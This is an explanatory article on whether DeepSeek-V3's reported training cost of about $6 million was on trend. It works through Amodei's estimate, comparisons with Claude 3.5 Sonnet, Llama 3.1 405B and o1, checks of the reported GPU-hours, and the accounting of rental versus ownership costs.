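# How to judge whether a cheap AI model's training cost is on trend

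## Why a low training cost needs a comparison

The training cost of an AI model is what its developer spends on the computing used to train it. For the most advanced language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, this cost has risen for years. But occasionally a developer reports a capable model that cost a small fraction of what its rivals' models cost. The developer may have found a much better way to train models, or it may just have trained its model later than the others, when any competent developer could have trained one for less.

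The best-known case is DeepSeek-V3. In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported spending under $6 million to train it. A month later the company released R1, a model built on V3 that matched or beat OpenAI's o1 on several tests. On January 27, 2025, shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell just under 17%. Carew, Cooper and Banerjee, in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, put the loss in market value at $593 billion, the largest any company had suffered in one day on Wall Street. Shares in power companies also fell, some further than Nvidia's, with Vistra losing 28%.

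Investors concluded that if a first-rate model costs $6 million, the world may need fewer chips, fewer data centers and less electricity than they had priced into shares. Morningstar's *AI stock rout* described a related worry that the billions large US technology companies were spending on AI infrastructure might not have been necessary. Another conclusion concerned US export controls, which have restricted the sale of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because engineers who are short of chips learn to use them efficiently.

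All of these conclusions assume that $6 million was surprisingly little. The figure was being compared with the cost of o1. Nusca's *DeepSeek* (2025) put it at 3% to 5% of what o1 reportedly cost to develop, which implies roughly $120 million to $200 million for o1. But the $6 million paid for V3, and the model that rivaled o1 was R1. A gap between two costs also means little unless we know how much costs would have fallen anyway over the same period. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) gives an example from image recognition. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Chips and methods had been improving throughout those years, but someone who saw only the two prices might think there had been a sudden breakthrough in 2021.

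If V3 cost about as much to train as expected for a model of its quality by late 2024, investors who already expected costs to fall learned little from it about future demand for chips. The Brookings argument also loses most of its evidence, since it depends on DeepSeek having become more efficient than developers with plenty of chips. But an on-trend cost would not show that the controls worked, because a Chinese company would still have kept pace.

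In an essay that January, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei offered a baseline by estimating how much cheaper V3 should have been than a roughly year-old American model if costs had followed their usual trend. Amodei runs Anthropic, a US competitor of DeepSeek, and favors strict export controls. To follow or check his estimate, readers need to know what developers pay for when they train a model.

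### How developers train a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers in two main stages.

In pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from internet text, through the model and has it predict each token from the ones before. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. The model gets most of its general knowledge at this stage. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a pretraining run on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts, which greatly reduces the computation needed.

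Post-training turns the pretrained model into something people can use. The developer first trains the model on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The next step is reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics or programming, a computer can score the answers automatically by checking the solutions. Reasoning models such as o1 and R1 are trained heavily with reinforcement learning, and they learn to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering.

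Developers usually report the size of a training run in GPU-hours, each of which is one AI chip working for one hour. Pretraining V3 took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Extending the amount of text the model could handle at once took another 119,000, and post-training took 5,000, less than 0.2% of the total. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training. He said that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were already working to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and beyond. For a later model, a cost figure that covers only pretraining could therefore leave out a large part of the total.

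### From arithmetic to dollars

Training consists of an enormous number of additions and multiplications. One such operation is a FLOP, and the total number of FLOP in a run is its training compute. The cost follows from four quantities:

GPU-hours = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip per hour × utilization)

cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It is always below 100%, because chips spend some time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

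By a standard rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six operations (FLOP) per token for each parameter in use: two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest training run in Epoch AI's published estimates, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26, some 150 times as many. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market that RAND describes as matching the performance of the H100. At 16-bit precision, the H100 can perform about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour. V3's pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, so each chip averaged about 1.2 × 10^18 operations an hour, or about a third of that peak. DeepSeek did much of the work in an 8-bit format, for which the chip's peak is twice as high, and utilization measured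 against that peak was about a sixth. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, pretraining cost $5.3 million and the whole run cost $5.576 million.

A developer can therefore lower its bill in several unrelated ways. It can find a method that needs fewer FLOP, keep its chips busier, buy better chips or pay less for them. It can also report a lower cost just by accounting for it differently. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) priced the training of leading models both at cloud rental rates and by the wear on chips the developer owns plus electricity. The rental figures were about twice as high on average, so two developers could report costs a factor of two apart for identical runs.

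### The scaling curve

If training methods stay the same, a model's capability improves fairly smoothly as training compute increases. This relation between the compute or money spent on training and the resulting capability is called the scaling curve. Amodei illustrates it with invented numbers in which each tenfold increase in cost adds 20 percentage points: a $1 million model might solve 20% of some set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

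Better methods move the whole curve. If an improvement makes training twice as efficient, a developer can reach 40% for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. It can also keep its budget and train a more capable model. On Amodei's numbers, $10 million would then achieve what $20 million did before, a score of about 46%. According to Amodei, developers regularly find small improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes medium ones of about 2 times, and very occasionally one of about 10 times. These gains multiply, so four small ones are worth about as much as a medium one.

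New chips shift the curve when its horizontal axis is money, and so does better training data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing and money behind AI, published an essay on software progress in its newsletter. The essay argues that data may account for more of the savings than new algorithms do. It also warns that treating the shift as one fixed factor simplifies it, since an improvement may save more on large training runs than on small ones.

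Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger model, is another way to reduce training costs. The essay's example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of BERT's capabilities using 3% of the training compute. Whoever trains the second model saves money, but someone had to pay to train the first.

A model can be cheap to train because it is less capable than the models people compare it with, or because the cost of reaching a given capability fell for all developers between one model's training and the other's. Only the savings that remain after accounting for both could come from the developer's own breakthrough. A figure of $6 million alone doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

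### Why spending rises as each capability gets cheaper

AI companies spend much more on training every year, even though the cost of reaching the same capability falls. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training cost of frontier models, the most advanced of their time, is growing by a factor of about 3.5 a year. Their training compute is growing faster, by a factor of about 5 a year, because each dollar also buys better chips.

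Amodei's explanation is that people picture AI as one product of constant quality that starts out expensive and then gets cheap. A developer might have $100 million and researchers who have just doubled the efficiency of training. It could build the 60% model for $50 million and keep the rest, or spend the full amount and reach about 66%. If those six points are worth more than $50 million to its customers, it will spend the money, and if they are worth a lot more, it will try to raise more money. Amodei thinks more capable models are so valuable that developers put all the savings back into training.

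Many people made a similar point in January 2025 by citing the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource can raise total consumption of it. Another essay in Epoch AI's newsletter reaches the same conclusion but questions the analogy, because better fuel economy in cars has tended to lower costs without much extra driving. It argues instead that better algorithms make large training runs more rewarding and that cheaper AI can take over work that people now do. It also concedes that the pattern could end. Spending on computing equipment rose to about 1% of US economic output by 2000, then shrank relative to the rest of the economy as the market became saturated.

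Spending on AI compute has kept growing so far. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that capital spending by the largest cloud companies would reach nearly $700 billion in 2026, with demand for compute still exceeding supply. Investors who sold in January 2025 because they expected less demand for chips were wrong about that. But the growth in spending doesn't show whether V3 was on trend, because spending could well have kept rising after a true breakthrough too. A method that needs a tenth of the compute would make the next large training run more attractive, provided it still worked at that scale.

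### Training cost, total spending and price

Part of the confusion in January 2025 came from comparing different kinds of cost. Amodei objected to the claim that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. The $6 million covered only the final training run, which produces the released model, and left out earlier experiments and failed attempts, while the billions were the spending of whole companies. Amodei said the final training run for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. DeepSeek's spending as a company would include its chips, reportedly 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, which Amodei valued at about $1 billion.

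A company's total spending includes salaries, the computing that answers customers' requests, and R&D compute. R&D compute is all the computing the company pays for to create models, including experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of Anthropic's late-2025 projections, that the company's expenses that year were about $9.7 billion, with $4.1 billion going to R&D compute and $2.7 billion to serving customers. Dividing any of these sums by the cost of another company's final training run gives a very large ratio that doesn't show which company trains models more efficiently.

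The price customers pay is also different from the training cost. DeepSeek announced that R1 was 20 to 50 times cheaper to use than o1, depending on the task. This is close to the ratio of 20 to 33 implied by the 3% to 5% comparison of development costs, so the two are easy to confuse. But price depends on the cost of running the model and the profit the seller wants, and RAND noted that some analysts thought DeepSeek's margins were thin. Prices also have their own trend. Epoch AI found that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Price and training cost can even move in opposite directions, because a developer may train a small model on far more text than usual, spending more on training to make each answer cheaper to produce.

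## The calculation and its first use on DeepSeek-V3

To judge a low training cost, take an older frontier model as the reference and work out what the new model should have cost if costs had kept falling at their usual rate. The estimate combines this yearly fall with an allowance for any shortfall in the new model's capability:

expected ratio = g^t × s

Here g is the annual decline factor, which is how many times cheaper it becomes each year to train a model of the same capability. The age gap, t, is the time in years between the training of the reference model and that of the new one. The capability factor, s, is how many times less compute the weaker model's capability needs than the reference model's, on the same scaling curve. The expected ratio is how many times cheaper than the reference model the new one should be if it is on trend. The figure to compare it with is

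actual ratio = reference model's cost ÷ new model's cost

If the actual ratio is well above the expected one, the developer has beaten the trend. If it is below, the model was expensive for its date and quality, even if its training cost was low.

### Why time and capability multiply

We can derive the formula with the invented coding scores that Amodei used to explain scaling. We use his $100 million model, which solves 60% of the tasks, as the reference and assume that g is 4.

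After a year, better methods have moved the curve, so a developer can reach the same 60% capability for $25 million. After half a year, the cost would have been $50 million, because half a year divides the cost by the square root of 4, which is 2. In general, t years divide the cost by g^t. Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, calls this kind of improvement catch-up, meaning that later developers use less compute to reach a capability some model has already reached.

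Now suppose the new model solves only 54% of the tasks, which puts it lower on the curve for the improved methods. Doubling spending on this curve adds about 6 points, so reaching 54% should cost half as much as reaching 60%, or $12.5 million. That makes s equal to 2 and the expected ratio 4 × 2 = 8. If the new model were better than the reference, it would be higher on the curve and s would be below 1.

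In this simple picture, the order of the steps doesn't matter, because an improvement that halves the cost of one level of capability halves the cost of every other level too. On a graph, the old and new scaling curves are parallel. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites experiments where the curves weren't parallel. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10^15 FLOP but 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If gains grow with scale like this, using a g measured on very large models will overestimate how much cheaper a smaller one should have become. This error is probably small compared with the uncertainty in g itself when the models are less than a year apart and their costs differ by a factor of about five.

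### Amodei's estimate for V3

Amodei used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, his own company's model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o as reference models. His value for g was 4, which he offered as a guess. In a 2020 paper, his team had suggested 1.68 a year, but he thought progress had sped up a good deal since, and the old figure left out gains from better hardware and from running it more efficiently.

He concluded from it that a model 3 to 4 times cheaper than Sonnet or GPT-4o would have been ordinary by January 2025. He also judged V3 to be worse than those models by a factor of about 2 on the scaling curve. Multiplying 4 by 2, he said it would be normal for V3 to cost about 8 times less than American models developed a year earlier. DeepSeek's reported $5.576 million for the final training run was not 8 times less than the cost of Sonnet, which he gave as "a few $10M's". He therefore called DeepSeek "on-trend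 at best and probably not even that".

He still credited DeepSeek with new engineering work, including its handling of the memory that a model needs for long texts and its unusually aggressive use of mixture of experts. Inventions like these produce the yearly fall in cost, and a developer that neither made nor copied any would soon drop behind the trend. The savings were expected, but he found it new that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate them.

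The chip analysts Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) made much the same case two days later in *DeepSeek Debates*. They also used a figure of 4 a year and said it was unsurprising that V3 could beat GPT-4o, which was by then more than half a year old. But they disagree with Amodei about s. If V3 beats GPT-4o, s is 1 or less for that pair of models, whereas Amodei put GPT-4o ahead by a factor of 2.

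His estimate has other weaknesses. He heads a competitor of DeepSeek, and he was one of the few people who knew what Sonnet had cost, but he chose not to give the number. "A few $10M's" could be $20 million or $40 million. Anthropic described the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet in almost the same words, according to a note that Willison (2025) reproduced, so the phrase doesn't narrow the range much. The factor of 2 was also a guess, which he introduced with "let's say". He added that it was generous to V3, so he apparently thought the true gap was wider.

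He also checked this against Sonnet, which came out 15 months after the original GPT-4 and outscored it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price. He considered this a steeper fall than V3's, though it compares prices rather than training costs.

### What his own dates imply

A factor of 8 requires a full year between the two training runs. Amodei wrote at the end of January 2025 that Sonnet was trained 9 to 12 months earlier, so roughly between late January and late April 2024. DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December. Amodei described the American models as 7 to 10 months older than V3. The factor of 3 to 4 fits the time between Sonnet's training and his essay better than the time between the two models.

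With t at 7 to 10 months and g still at 4, the trend accounts for a 2.2- to 3.2-fold fall. Multiplying by his s of 2 gives an expected ratio of about 4.5 to 6.3. In an interview with ChinaTalk soon afterwards, he gave a looser timing, comparing V3 with models trained six months to a year earlier. Six months would lower the expected ratio to 4.

The actual ratio depends on Sonnet's exact cost, which he withheld. If Sonnet cost $20 million, it was 3.6 times as expensive as V3. At $30 million the ratio is 5.4, and at $40 million it is 7.2. So V3 was a little expensive for the trend if Sonnet cost $20 million, on trend at $30 million and a little cheap at $40 million. By his factor of 8, V3 was on trend only if Sonnet cost $45 million. With the corrected dates, V3 was on trend if Sonnet cost $25 million to $35 million, the middle of what most people would understand by "a few tens of millions".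 His conclusion that V3 was about on trend still holds after the correction, but his stronger suggestion that it fell short of the trend holds only if Sonnet's cost was at the low end of a few tens of millions.

The calculation so far assumes that g is 4, but other estimates range widely. The table below repeats it with 1.68, the 2020 figure, and with 3, Epoch AI's figure for pretraining. It also includes 10, the best guess in Epoch AI's later essay on software progress, and 20, which Scher considers most likely for catch-up. In every row, s is 2 and the age gap is 7 to 10 months. The last three columns show whether V3 cost more or less than the trend implies.

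| g | Fall over 7–10 months | Expected ratio | If Sonnet cost $20M (actual ratio 3.6) | If Sonnet cost $30M (actual ratio 5.4) | If Sonnet cost $40M (actual ratio 7.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68 | 1.4–1.5 | 2.7–3.1 | less | less | less |
| 3 | 1.9–2.5 | 3.8–5.0 | slightly more | slightly less | less |
| 4 | 2.2–3.2 | 4.5–6.3 | more | on trend | slightly less |
| 10 | 3.8–6.8 | 7.7–13.6 | more | more | slightly more |
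| 20 | 5.7–12.1 | 11.5–24.3 | more | more | more |

The formula can also be used to find the g at which V3 would have been exactly on trend, by dividing the actual ratio by s and raising the result to the power 1/t. If Sonnet cost $30 million, that g is between 3.3 and 5.5, depending on the age gap. At $20 million it is between 2.0 and 2.7, and at $40 million between 4.6 and 8.9. For all three Sonnet costs, V3 was cheaper than the trend predicts if costs fall less than twofold a year, and more expensive if they fall tenfold. For rates in between, the answer depends on how much Anthropic spent on Sonnet. The cells marked "slightly" are not worth arguing over, since a change of a few million dollars or a few weeks could flip several of them.

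The guess for s matters just as much. In *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, Willison took the benchmarks to show that V3 was Sonnet's equal. If so, s is 1, the expected ratio at g = 4 drops to between 2.2 and 3.2, and V3 cost less than the trend implies at all three prices. If Amodei was being generous and the true factor was 3, the expected ratio rises to between 6.7 and 9.5, and V3 is on trend only at the $40 million price. Whether V3 counts as a breakthrough can therefore depend on how good it is compared with Sonnet.

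### Better chips

Part of the usual fall in cost comes from better chips, and Amodei's 4 seems to include them, since he faulted the older figure for leaving out hardware. But DeepSeek may not have had better chips than Anthropic. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek's H800s have the same computing power as H100s but less bandwidth between chips. Amodei did not say which chips trained Sonnet. If they were H100s, or anything similar in speed and price, then hardware gave DeepSeek no advantage, and a g that includes hardware makes the expected ratio too high.

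The correction is modest. Epoch AI's growth rates for frontier models, about 3.5 times a year for training cost and 5 times for training compute, imply that a dollar buys roughly 1.4 times as much computing each year. Dividing 4 by this factor gives 2.8, which lowers the expected ratio to between 3.6 and 4.7. V3 would then be on trend if Sonnet cost $20 million, and somewhat cheaper than the trend implies if Sonnet cost $30 million.

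In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues reached a similar number by a different method. They tracked the price of running openly available models, where competition keeps profits low, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left an improvement of about 3 times a year. This estimate is only indirect support because it concerns the cost of using models rather than training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists it with Amodei's 4 as measures of algorithmic progress and finds them nearly the same. The difference between 3 and 4 is unimportant for many purposes, but here it is enough to move V3 from on trend to slightly ahead of it.

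The rental price of the same chip can fall over time, which complicates the comparison. If Anthropic had paid $3 an hour for chips that DeepSeek priced at $2, the actual ratio would include a factor of 1.5 unrelated to either company's methods. A comparison in dollars should then put the fall in rental prices back into g. Comparing GPU-hours on similar chips is cleaner, but this requires a reference model whose developer has published them.

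### Llama as the reference model

Meta published the GPU-hours used to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. Willison compared the two totals: 30.84 million GPU-hours for Llama and 2.788 million for V3, a ratio of 11. Meta used H100s, so neither company's chips were much faster than the other's. Meta released Llama in July 2024, five months before V3 came out. *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante* reports that V3 outperformed Llama on key benchmarks, so s is at most 1. With g at 4, the expected ratio after five months is 1.8, so V3 took about a sixth of the computing expected from the trend.

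The release dates are only a stand-in for the training dates, and Meta must have finished training before July. But even an age gap of a full year would raise the expected ratio only to 4. At that rate, costs take almost 21 months to fall by a factor of 11. For them to fall that far in five months, g would have to be about 320.

DeepSeek and Meta both trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so DeepSeek didn't save by using less text. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, while V3 uses 37 billion, and that difference alone makes V3's training about 11 times smaller in FLOP. DeepSeek's achievement was to make V3 at least as capable as Llama with so much less arithmetic per token. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* attributes this to algorithmic improvements including mixture of experts and a more efficient attention mechanism, the part of the model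 that relates each word to the others.

Epoch AI's essay on compute spending nevertheless says that V3's improvement over Llama shouldn't be viewed as "highly unusual", because the compute needed for a given level of pretraining performance has been shrinking about threefold a year. But the essay describes V3 as matching or exceeding Llama with about a tenth of the compute. At the threefold rate, a tenfold reduction would take about two years, and five months would bring only a 1.6-fold reduction. The threefold estimate is very uncertain, but even the top of its 95% range, 64-fold a year, gives only a 5.7-fold reduction over five months. The essay adds that improvements in post-training would make the rate faster, but it gives no figure that would close the gap.

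Epoch AI's conclusion could still be right if Llama was a poor reference. An average yearly rate describes how the most efficient methods improve, so it is a poor guide to the difference between two models if one developer was already well behind those methods. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, which strongly praises V3's performance per FLOP, remarks that DeepSeek's numbers "made Meta look wasteful with GPUs". A commenter on Scher's post went further and called Llama 3.1 405B one of a few models widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with large amounts of compute.

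Scher replied by removing Llama and another suspect model, xAI's Grok 3, from his data. His average estimate of the yearly fall in compute dropped from 57 times to 44 times, his median stayed at 16, and the commenter conceded that the two models weren't responsible for the result. That settles the dispute about his estimate of g, but it doesn't show that Llama was efficient, which is what matters for judging V3.

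At DeepSeek's price of $2 per GPU-hour, training Llama would have cost about $62 million. If Sonnet cost $30 million and Amodei's values for g and s were right, then by July 2024 a developer with Anthropic's methods could have trained a model of V3's quality, and so roughly of Llama's, for about $10 million. The comparisons with Sonnet and Llama can both be correct only if Meta used about six times as much compute as Anthropic would have needed.

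A factor of six is a large gap between two rich American companies at the same moment, but Scher gives a larger one. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week after xAI released Grok 3, at a similar level of capability, and the estimates of their training compute differ by about a factor of ten. A week of progress in training efficiency does not explain that difference. Epoch AI also mentions that GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Read as a trend, this would mean that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of more than 200 million a year. If models like Grok 3 and Grok 4 were the reference, almost any competent newcomer would look exceptionally efficient.

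Much of V3's lead over Llama, then, probably reflects how Meta trained Llama. In line with this, Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* compares V3 with models from leading American developers and guesses that DeepSeek is about six months behind them in the efficiency of its methods. At g = 4, a six-month lag doubles the cost, so one of those developers could have trained a model like V3 for about $2.8 million. But this is an outsider's guess about companies that don't publish their training compute. Llama has exact figures but is probably a bad reference, and the only figure for the better reference is "a few $10M's".

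Comparing V3 with an older model gives a less dramatic result. Epoch AI puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or six times V3's total. At g = 4, the compute needed for equal capability would fall by a factor of 11 over the 21 months between the two releases. V3 is the better model, so s is below 1 here, and V3 is exactly on trend if its capability would have taken about twice GPT-4's compute on the same scaling curve. That is plausible, so this comparison gives little sign of a sudden break in the trend.

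Investors were comparing R1 with OpenAI's o1, which is the hardest comparison to use. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives R1 about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and o1 a speculative 4 × 10^25, again a factor of ten. OpenAI first released a version of o1 in September 2024, four months before R1, which at g = 4 would account for a factor of only 1.6. But the estimate for o1 assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the added training. Nearly all of the compute would then belong to GPT-4o, which was already on sale in May 2024. The age gap should therefore be measured between the training of the two base models, which makes it at least several months longer than the gap between the launches of o1 and R1. This raises the expected ratio to 2.2 or more. If the estimate for o1 is roughly right, R1 still used much less compute than the trend predicts.

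### Counting one gap twice

People often use an older frontier model of equal capability as the reference. For example, they might say that a Chinese model has just reached the level of last year's best American model. In that case s is 1, because the two models are equally capable. The age gap already accounts for the new model trailing today's frontier, so applying a further discount for that would be a mistake.

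Suppose a leading developer spent $100 million on a model a year ago and $300 million on a better one today, and a newcomer now matches the year-old model. With g at 4, the newcomer should have spent about $25 million. Starting from today's $300 million model gives the same result. In that case t is zero, so s accounts for the whole difference. Matching the older model costs $25 million on today's scaling curve, so s is 12, and $300 million divided by 12 is $25 million.

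The error is to start from the year-old model, divide its $100 million by 4 for the year that has passed, and then divide by 12 again because the new model is behind today's best. That gives an expected cost of about $2 million. A new model that cost $10 million, and so beat the trend by a factor of 2.5, would seem to have cost almost five times too much. The mistake always makes the new model look less impressive than it is.

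Amodei avoids it if V3 really was worse than Sonnet. He applied his factor of 2 to the performance gap between V3 and Sonnet, the same model whose cost and training date he used. But he also described V3 as close in performance to American models 7 to 10 months older. A reader who takes "close" to mean "equal" has to drop the factor of 2, which at g = 4 leaves an expected ratio of 2.2 to 3.2. His figure of 8 also can't be applied to every American model about a year old, because it includes the factor of 2 for weaker performance, which doesn't apply to a model like Llama that V3 at least equaled.

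## What developers' own cost reports count

Dividing one training cost by another makes sense only if both figures count the same things. Amodei gave no breakdown of what Anthropic spent on Sonnet, but DeepSeek published one for V3 that is detailed enough for outsiders to check much of it.

### What the $5.576 million covers

Pretraining accounts for about 96% of DeepSeek's reported total, and post-training for only $10,000. DeepSeek calculated these dollar figures from its GPU-hours, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. It may not have paid these amounts, because it mostly runs its own data centers, according to Patel and colleagues.

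The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that its reported training cost excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one component of a model and retrain it to see how much that component contributes. DeepSeek disclosed this limit a month before the January 2025 sell-off.

One of the excluded experiments was large, and its compute can be estimated. To check that one design choice, 8-bit arithmetic, would not harm the model, DeepSeek trained models of two sizes on about a trillion tokens and compared them with 16-bit versions. The larger size was similar to V2, its previous model, which uses 21 billion parameters per token. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training a model of that size once in each format takes about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This is about 8% of V3's pretraining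 compute, or about $400,000 at V3's cost per operation.

Failed attempts are harder to estimate. DeepSeek reported that it never rolled back to an earlier checkpoint during V3's pretraining, so the final run probably contains little repeated work. Any runs it abandoned earlier would count as prior research.

The breakdown also has no line for salaries or for collecting and cleaning 14.8 trillion tokens of text. A guest on the Lex Fridman Podcast argued in *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters* that copying V3 without DeepSeek's data would cost far more than renting the same GPU-hours. During post-training, DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability into V3 from an R1-series model, and the breakdown has no line for training that model either.

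These omissions don't invalidate a comparison with a reference model if that model's cost leaves out the same items. Amodei's figure for Sonnet also covered only the final training run.

### Checking the GPU-hours from outside

An outsider can check whether the chips could have done the work in the time DeepSeek reported. V3's parameter and token counts imply about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining. Spread over the reported 2.664 million GPU-hours, that is about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, or roughly 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak. This is an ordinary speed, since the same calculation gives 33% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, using Meta's figures. If DeepSeek had reported a tenth of the hours, its chips would have needed to run at 3.5 times their 16-bit peak, which is impossible even with 8-bit arithmetic because that only doubles the peak.

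*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports measurements from the same cluster. It gives a figure of 250 billion operations per token. The rule of thumb gives 222 billion, but it leaves out the operations that attention needs to compare tokens with one another. The engineers measured 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips, or 3.85 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, which is 39% of the 16-bit peak. At that pace, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days and 2.67 million GPU-hours, almost exactly what DeepSeek had reported. The agreement shows that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with one another, but it isn't independent confirmation.

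DeepSeek may have calculated its total by multiplying a typical rate by the number of tokens instead of adding up logged hours. It gave a rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly 2,664,000 GPU-hours. If so, the total leaves out any time that chips stood idle after a crash. This omission is probably small, given how stable DeepSeek said the run was.

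*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) provides a more independent check by estimating the amount of training text from the size of the model. It uses the Chinchilla rule, a common guideline of about 20 tokens per parameter. Applied to all 671 billion parameters, the rule gives 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek reported. The paper's formulas then predict 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. The predicted cost is $2.9 million because the paper assumes a lower price per GPU-hour than DeepSeek did. But the rule is weak evidence of how much text a particular developer used, since Meta, for example, trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 37 tokens per parameter.

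Epoch AI also considered the suspicion that DeepSeek had understated its training cost and found it implausible. The arithmetic supports that view for the reported run, but it relies on a token count that nobody outside DeepSeek can check. The parameter count can be checked by anyone who downloads V3. The calculation also tests only the ratio of work to time. If DeepSeek had used twice the tokens and twice the hours it reported, the result would still be 35%. If it had used twice the reported tokens in the reported hours, its chips would have run at 69% of their 16-bit peak, or 35% of their 8-bit peak, which would be fast but not impossible.

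The audit rules out a large understatement of the hours if the token count is right, but readers have to take the token count on trust. The audit also can't detect earlier runs.

### Rental price and ownership cost

Each dollar added to the hourly price of a chip adds $2.8 million to V3's cost. DeepSeek's $2 is a rental price. An owner's costs are instead electricity and the value the chips lose during the run.

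Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, assumed that chips keep about 72% of their value after a year, because newer chips offer more computing per dollar. Their formula for this loss comes to

loss per GPU-hour ≈ value of the chip when training starts × 0.32 ÷ 8,760

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Amodei's valuation of DeepSeek's chips comes to about $20,000 each. At that value, a chip loses about $0.74 an hour.

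An owner also has to pay for servers, networking and electricity. Cottier and colleagues found that chips made up 44% of the cost of ownership on average. At that share, the full cost would be about $1.67 an hour and V3's total would be $4.7 million. Amodei's valuation may already include servers and networking. In that case only electricity, roughly a tenth of the cost, has to be added, and V3's total would be $2.3 million. Both totals are below the rental figure, as expected, because a rental price also has to cover the owner's profit and the hours when nobody rents the chip.

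Buying the hardware costs much more than either. At $20,000 each, V3's 2,048 chips would cost $41 million. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware cost $800 million to buy, while energy and the value the hardware lost during training came to $40 million. The purchase price matters for whether a newcomer can afford to enter the business, but it is the wrong figure for comparing how efficiently two companies train models, because the chips remain useful afterwards. Patel and colleagues' estimate that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history therefore does not contradict the $5.576 million.

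Rental figures and ownership costs typically differ by a factor of two, which at g = 4 equals six months of normal progress. If a developer publishes a dollar cost but no GPU-hours, the reader should at least use the same kind of price, rental or ownership, for both models.

### DeepSeek-R1's $294,000

DeepSeek gave no training cost for R1 when it released the model in January 2025. It reported a figure of $294,000 later that year, in the version of its paper published in the journal Nature. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reported it alongside a 2023 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. Taken at face value, the two figures would make R1 at least 340 times cheaper to train.

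But R1 is a further-trained version of V3's base model, which is V3 before its own post-training. The $294,000 covers only this further training. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that it was in addition to the roughly $6 million DeepSeek spent on the base model.

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) divides the sum into three parts. The largest is for R1-Zero, a separate model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of good answers. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek developed R1 with additional training stages. The other two are for creating training examples and for training R1 itself. The table adds them to the cost of the base model.

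| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,930,000 | $5,860,000 |

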